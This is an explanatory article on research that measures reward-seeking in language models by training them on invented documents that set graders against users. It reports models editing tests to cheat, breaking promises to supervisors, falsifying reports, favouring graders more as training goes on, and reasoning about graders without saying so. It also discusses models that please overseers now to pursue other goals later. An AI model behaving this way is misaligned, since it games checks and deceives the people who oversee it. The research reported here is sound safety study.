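The researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents, rather than using a prompt, which the model might disbelieve or recognise as a test. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that users prefer the alternative, while the other learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second. If the figures were 90 and 20 per cent, the gap would be 70 points. The documents gave graders and users opposite preferences because a model that knew only what graders preferred might assume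 that users agreed, and use that style to please users.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

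They also tested models whose training by Redwood had taught them to cheat by editing the tests that checked their code. Cheating alone wouldn't show that a model wants reward, since it may have learned only a narrow trick. But the documents never mentioned the trick, and the average gap for one coding style was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, against 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose much less, from 2 points to 15.

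The most direct evidence about training comes from OpenAI's o3. Højmark and colleagues examined four versions saved during a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions more often favoured the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

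Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its task without that tool. These are the shares of runs in which it broke its promise:

| What the documents taught the model | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
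| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. A fixed desire to finish tasks can't explain the late version's behaviour, because the model usually gave up the task when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A fixed desire to be honest can't explain it either. A second test, in which the model could falsify official reports, showed the same pattern.

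*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a late version of o3 that had to produce a random odd number. It noticed a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. The example was selected, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is. Newer models show signs of something similar. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 reasoned about graders more as training went on, sometimes without saying so. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward.

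These results make it hard to maintain that trained models never act for the sake of reward. But most of them come from short coding tasks, and the growth over time was observed in a single training run. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways, although this would not easily explain why the cheating models differed from the originals.

The experiments also measure something broader than Turner's reward-seeker. A model may follow the grader because it treats the grader's standards as the definition of the task, and none of these tests gave the model a way to raise the reward signal directly. Højmark and colleagues also count models that please the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to their goals. The 2026 list *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* treats it as an open question whether reward-seeking makes a model harder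 to align with its developers' intentions. According to the list, the case for worry is strongest when a model pleases its overseers now to accomplish something else later.

A model might do what it is rewarded for so that it can later pursue a goal about what happens after it is shut down. For example, a robot might mow for years so that it can plant one tree before its owner scraps it. To detect such a goal, researchers would have to convince the robot that no further reward was coming and see whether it still planted the tree. But a robot that wanted reward might also plant the tree, if it didn't believe the researchers or always acted as though it were in training.
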